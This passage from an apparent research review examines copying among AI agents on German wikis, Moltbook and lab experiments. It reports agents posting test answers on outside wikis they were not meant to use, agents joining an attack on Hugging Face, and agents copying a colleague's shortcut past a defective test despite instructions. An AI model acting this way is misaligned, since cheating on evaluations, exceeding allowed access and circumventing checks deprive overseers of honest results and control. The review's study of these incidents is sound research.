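| Monitor and impose sanctions | By analogy, from collusion | Constant enforcement, and copying is hard to detect |
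| Filter a coordinator's messages | By analogy, from manipulation | Someone has to check the claims |

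## Do the findings carry over to deployed agents?

Nearly all the evidence comes from settings that researchers designed, with songs, letters or exam questions in place of real work. The most detailed record of agents influencing one another outside such settings comes from a few small German wikis (websites that visitors can edit), where OpenAI's agents left notes for each other in May and June 2026. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compares what the agents wrote with what they could have seen beforehand.

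### An unplanned message board

The agents were taking timed tests that involved looking up figures on public statistics websites. Each test had five or six versions of a question, typically ten to ninety minutes apart. The agents weren't meant to write on outside websites, but they found that they could. An agent that had reached the fourth question would post its answers, and an agent still on the second could use them to prepare. Four independent researchers published the record in September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

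The agents kept no memory after their test ended, so one batch could pass information to the next only through the wiki. Because the wiki had no index, agents had to guess a page's name or look for it in the list of recent edits.

The record contains 14,591 saved versions of 4,579 pages. De Marzo and colleagues removed the accounts known to be human and focused on the 1,201 usernames that had written on at least one page about a test question. These usernames account for 5,929 edits and were typically active for two hours. Including all 3,099 usernames didn't change the conclusions.

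### Which page to write on

When an agent added to a page for the first time, that page appeared among the last 100 edits in 89% of cases. An agent's chance of choosing a page was nearly proportional to the page's share of those edits, with a slope of 0.87. A page with 20 of the last 100 edits therefore attracted about a fifth of the choices.

Pages with many recent edits usually also have many past writers, so De Marzo and colleagues measured their effects separately. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, agents were about eight times as likely to choose one with ten recent edits as one with a single recent edit. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, the number of past writers mattered much less. The chance of being chosen rose about 2.3-fold once a page had a few writers, then stayed flat up to fifty writers.

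The song experiment's counts included every earlier recommendation, but on the wiki, a page dropped out of view once agents stopped editing it, however popular it had been.

Recency can still concentrate attention, since every edit moves a page back to the top of the list. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that opened a new page 26% of the time, the same rate as the real agents, and otherwise picked one of the last 100 edits at random. The table shows how many pages attracted each number of writers.

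| Different names on the page | Wiki | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The fit is good evidence for the model, because the 26% came directly from the record and wasn't adjusted to produce these figures.

### What to call itself

The agents chose their own usernames and built them from a small stock of words, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 words in total, but only 256 different ones. "Open" appears in 432 names, "Agent" in 295 and "Scout" in 138.

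Here too, agents copied roughly in proportion. If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers put it in theirs. Older names had little influence. In a joint fit, the last thirty names had a weight of 0.83 and the thirty before them had 0.19. The names on the page where an agent first wrote predicted its own name better than the recent edits did, with weights of 0.64 and 0.37.

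The most common pieces seemed to keep changing rather than become locked in. "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June, and about two of the five most common pieces changed from one day to the next.

A simple simulation reproduces how often agents used each piece of a name. Each simulated newcomer builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93% chance of copying one from the last thirty names, and otherwise it invents one. The simulation produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki, and its most common piece appears in 477 names, compared with 432. De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7% invention rate to produce these two matches, so the matches aren't independent evidence. The simulation also fits the frequencies of the other pieces, which is better evidence.

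### How to word a message

The third choice was between two ways of writing the same thing. De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 such pairs. For each pair, they compared the form an agent used first with the forms already on the page.

| Kind of choice | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
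| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

These agents follow the straight-line response curve with floors described earlier. A floor is the chance that an agent uses a form it doesn't see anyone else using. On pages that used only "#4", 5% of agents still wrote "R4", and on pages that used only "confirmed", 14% wrote "CONFIRMED". The slopes and floors don't add up to exactly 1 because the slopes cover only first uses, while the floors also cover later ones.

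The floors determine how long a chance imbalance lasts. Suppose that after ten uses on a page, one form is 20 points above its long-run share. If every agent follows the page's full tally, then after a hundred uses the excess will still average about 16 points for a coined term and about 10 for a typographic habit. An arbitrary new term can therefore persist for a long time, while typography slowly returns to the model's usual habits.

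In 348 cases, most of the earlier uses on the page had one form and most of the recent uses elsewhere had the other. Agents chose the page's form 72% of the time. As a result, they never settled on one style across the wiki. Two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages. The clustered networks in the naming game similarly ended up with different local conventions.

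A simulation that combined the page choice with the wording rule gave a gap of 15 points. Its predictions of how often uses match were off by about 6 to 7 points on average. De Marzo and colleagues describe each of their three models as having a single free parameter, but this one has two fitted floors for each of the 17 pairs, so it is a weaker test than the page model.

### Copying, or the same task?

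De Marzo and colleagues point out that usernames don't correspond exactly to agents, because an agent could rename itself and several could use the same generic name. They argue that renaming can only make copying look weaker than it was. They also note that nobody logged what the agents read, so their analysis shows that the visible text predicts what an agent wrote, but not that the agent read it. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a separate reconstruction of the incident, also used the wiki operator's request log, which could help show which pages agents opened.

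A more serious problem is that agents were working on the same tasks at the same time. Suppose a fifth of them are answering questions about OECD statistics. Their page will account for roughly a fifth of recent edits, and roughly a fifth of new arrivals will need it. Arrivals would then choose pages in proportion to recent edits even if each one just looked for the page about its own question. This could also explain why old, popular pages attracted so few newcomers, since the tests they related to had finished. The page simulation contains no information about tasks, so it can't rule this out.

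Some of the fashions in names may have the same cause. "OECD" was popular in names on 20 June, but the OECD was also a source of test questions. Copies of an OpenAI model might also choose names containing "OpenAI" or "Agent" without seeing any other names.

The wording results are harder to explain this way, because a question about trade statistics gives an agent no reason to write "#4" instead of "R4". They are the strongest evidence of copying on the wiki, but the record still has no independent baseline.

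It's also unclear why so many agents used the same wiki. Willison suggests on his weblog that training may have taught the model where to look, in which case later agents could have arrived without following anyone. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that the wiki's investigators couldn't determine whether the tasks were part of training or evaluation.

An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 (Greenblatt, 2026). But this number doesn't by itself show that the agents copied one another.

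### Was it a mistake to converge?

Meeting on the same pages helped the agents. An agent that needed an answer was more likely to find it on a page that others were using, and more likely to understand it if everyone labelled the questions the same way. Agents also reached the same question at different times, so the earlier ones had information to pass on. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* estimates that the typical head start was at most 3.4 hours.

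The same reconstruction found no report of the agents receiving feedback on whether their answers were correct, and some of them looked for substitute signals. One agent worked through every possibility of a random-number generator and reported its counts correctly, but drew a conclusion that is refuted by calculating what chance alone would produce. Agents without feedback can spread a wrong answer as easily as a right one. The copying analysis doesn't show how often wrong answers spread, because it covers pages, names and wording but not answers.

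Good coordination was the problem for OpenAI, because agents that share answers spoil a test. Simon distinguishes whether a group coordinates well, whether its shared beliefs are accurate, and whether it stays within what it is authorised to do. The wiki agents coordinated fairly well on something they weren't supposed to do. Simon also notes that some agents in the 2026 incidents declined to take part or challenged their peers.

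De Marzo and colleagues worry most that outsiders could steer such a group. If agents copy terms in proportion to how often they appear, and new terms have floors near zero, whoever writes first sets the convention for later arrivals without needing access to the models. This follows from the copying rule, but nobody tested it by planting a term and measuring its spread. A group that adopts an arbitrary label for question four might not adopt a false answer as readily, especially if its members can look up the right one.

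### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic-based communities, comment, and vote on each other's posts, and the platform can rank posts by votes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers Moltbook's first eight months, with about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 185,000 active agents.

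Comments on Moltbook were spread very unevenly, with some 62% of them on the roughly 0.5% of posts that had at least 100 comments. Some of this concentration came from spam, since a few flooded posts contained about half of all the comments the researchers had stored. But the distribution remained very uneven after they removed those posts. Among posts with at least 100 comments, those with ten times as many comments were roughly 17 times rarer. On Reddit, where people write the posts, they are about five to eight times rarer, so the most popular discussions dominated somewhat less on Moltbook.

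Votes seem to have been much more concentrated than is typical in human social systems. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes.

Among the agents, a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, while on Reddit it had roughly ten times as many. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, the author's standing, the post's age or controversial content could explain this, and none did.

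They attribute these patterns to agents that follow majorities and favour popular content. That's plausible, but uneven attention is weak evidence of herding. Some posts may be more interesting, and the platform shows some to more agents. Every new agent, for example, joins the same five default communities. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that the largest cascades of activity were heavily concentrated in one core community. There are also no parallel copies of Moltbook, or a version with hidden votes, to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much a post's success depended on who saw it first.

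### How many of the posts came from people?

People configure Moltbook's agents, and early security flaws also let people post directly as an agent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If one person gives 88 agents the same instructions, their agreement is weak evidence that they follow one another.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used post timing to try to separate human from autonomous activity in the first two weeks. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

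Li also traced six topics that drew wide attention, such as claims of consciousness and an invented religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is indirect evidence of human involvement, because an agent may also post irregularly when its hosting is unreliable or when it finds little to respond to. Li checked the timing measure using a 44-hour platform outage, after which people had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% had irregular timing. However, accounts with irregular timing were no more likely to post promotional content or show other textual signs of human involvement. De Marzo and colleagues accept that they can't verify that the agents acted autonomously, but think there were too many posts for people to have controlled most of them individually.

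Li found little back-and-forth among the agents that looked autonomous. Nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and 86% of first contacts between agents came from finding a new post, not from following trending content or a mention. If agents mostly read what is new, Moltbook may resemble the wiki more than the song experiment, because agents would move on to newer posts before an early favourite could gain a lasting lead.

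### Did Moltbook's agents work together?

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for cooperation among 90,704 agents in the platform's first three weeks. Only 164 of 60,045 technical discussions met their criteria for collaboration, which required a technical keyword, at least three agents, at least five comments and a duration of at least half an hour. They counted 11 of the 164 (6.7%) as successful. On average, the collaborative threads scored 0.88 standard deviations below single-agent threads of similar length in the same communities.

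The scoring may make this result look worse than it was. A thread earned 30% of the score for containing code, 20% for including tests and 20% for valid syntax. The remaining 30% depended on the length and tone of the comments. A thread that solved a problem in plain English could therefore score at most 0.3, below the 0.5 needed for success. Yee and Koh also warn that the problems discussed by groups were probably harder. The result suggests that strangers on an open platform seldom write working code together. It does not suggest that having more agents made them worse at it, and the successful threads had more participants on average, 21 against 9.4.

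Yee and Koh also tracked how phrases spread. They found 10,323 "cascades", but a two-word phrase could count as a cascade if two agents used it. Copies of the same model will share many such phrases without reading each other, and the data don't show which model each agent ran on. In one statistical model, agents became more likely to adopt a phrase as they saw it more often, though with diminishing returns. In another, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Neither result is good evidence that agents followed a growing majority.

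*The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises other research that found shallow replies, few mutual exchanges and many near-duplicate posts. So agents on the same platform can produce very similar text while hardly responding to one another.

### How deployment differs from the laboratory

Neither record shows agents doing ordinary paid work. The wiki agents were taking tests, and Moltbook is largely a place for people to try out their agents. To predict what agents will do in a software company or a bank, we have to consider how conditions there differ from those in the experiments.

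Most of the experiments used copies of a single model. A company that runs many agents on one model faces the same risk of herding, whereas an open platform will have a mixture of models. A mixture probably reduces herding, because some models follow a majority less readily than others, but the reduction may be small when the models share preferences. Identical agents can also divide up work. In *Agensh* (2026), up to 1,024 agents worked on programming tasks with the same prompt apart from an ID. Groups of eight agreed on how their parts of the program should fit together and then built them separately, and agents in groups of 128 began to specialise. An agent that can see another already doing a job may have good reason to do something else.

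Agents can also check the results of much paid work, which they can't do for the choice between k and z. This should reduce herding if they run the checks. Checking will do little to reduce herding on file names, formats or the choice between two similar libraries, the kind of choice that the wiki agents copied most closely. Real tasks also make it less likely that a model will recognise a famous experiment, a problem raised by the PIMMUR audit.

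A faulty check can make copying worse. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes 17 experiments by Vaid, of Harvard Business School, on programming tasks with a defective automated test. The agents were told not to circumvent the test and could report the defect instead. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rules themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. This difference is strong evidence of peer influence. But the accepted shortcut also showed agents that it worked, so they may have been learning from a colleague's success rather than conforming for its own sake.

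Incentives probably affect how much deployed agents copy each other. Agents in the song and letter experiments gained nothing by agreeing, but deployed agents often have a test to pass or a target to meet. They will tend to copy more when copying helps them do that, as on the wiki, and less when copying late hurts them, as in a market. An operator who rewards passing a test may therefore get agents that copy ways of passing it.

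Agents in the song and letter experiments remembered no earlier turns, while deployed agents often keep notes for weeks. Longer memory will probably make groups slower to converge and slower to change once they have. An agent with its own record can weigh it against what it sees. When a wiki agent's earlier wording disagreed with the page, the agent followed the page about half the time for coined terms and typographic habits, but 77% of the time for near-synonyms. Notes can also preserve a bad convention, particularly if several agents share them.

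Deployed agents can usually gather more evidence than agents in experiments, by running code or searching documents. This should reduce herding, although agents that all find the same faulty document will share its errors. Deployed agents also miss much of what their peers write. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents left about a third of the messages they received unread, and they read only 21 to 23% before making their first edit. Exposure tests put peers' answers directly into the prompt, so they probably overstate how much messages influence agents in this kind of work. Agents in the shared codebases often had the opposite problem to herding. They replaced a colleague's edits because they mistook them for failed attempts at their own task.

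Human review is largely missing from the experiments. It should reduce herding when a reviewer checks the work independently and the agents learn the result, but it won't help if the reviewer treats a unanimous vote as proof. The closest evidence is from one of Vaid's experiments, where Newsroom America reports that an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution, yet 59 of 172 agents still broke the rules. Rejecting bad work may therefore stop it from being used without stopping agents from copying it. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% after the experimenters planted a violation, but warnings from other agents limited its spread.

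Many of the experiments used models from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may herd less on some tasks, as the more capable models did in the song experiment, but an operator can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem. Current models differ widely. In Vaid's experiments, according to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a colleague's accepted shortcut 84 times and spotted the faulty test every time, while other models were much more susceptible. The wiki agents were in use at OpenAI in mid-2026 and still seem to have copied one another's wording.

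### What operators would need to record

An operator can't tell from the usual records, such as final answers and success rates, whether agents herded. The next table lists what else the operator would need.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What could the agent see? | The full context before each choice, with the order of messages and any counts or rankings |
| Did it read a message? | When the agent opened each message or file |
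| What would it have chosen alone? | A private answer before it sees its peers' answers |
| Did its peers change its choice? | Repeated runs of the same step with and without their messages |
| Did the agents share a cause? | Each agent's model version, instructions, task and documents |
| Did a person intervene? | Whether a person, a schedule or another agent triggered each action |
| Was the group right? | The eventual outcome, from a source independent of the vote |

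Of these, operators are probably least likely to have the repeated runs. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) shows why those runs matter. It paired agents that received another agent's message with agents that started from the same answer but received no message. Of 720 pairs on a set of medical questions, only the agent with the message was right in 86, and only the agent without it was right in 75. Overall accuracy was just 1.5 percentage points higher with messages, although one agent was right and the other wrong in 22% of pairs. This comparison doesn't prove that an agent adopted its peer's answer, and some of the differences will be due to chance. Running each step several times without messages would show how many.

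Large logs are also hard to analyse. METR (2026) had more than 70,000 messages and files for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A simple record of each agent's private and public choices would be far easier to check.

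The public record is also a poor guide to how often agents influence one another, because it contains only the cases that someone found and kept. Soon after the wiki report came out, volunteers found other sites where agents had posted, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside experts run the models involved. With that access, an investigator could give the wiki agents the same tests with blank pages, and again with "R4" and "#4" swapped on the pages. The blank pages would provide the missing baseline, and the swapped pages would show whether agents copy what they see or write what they would have written anyway.
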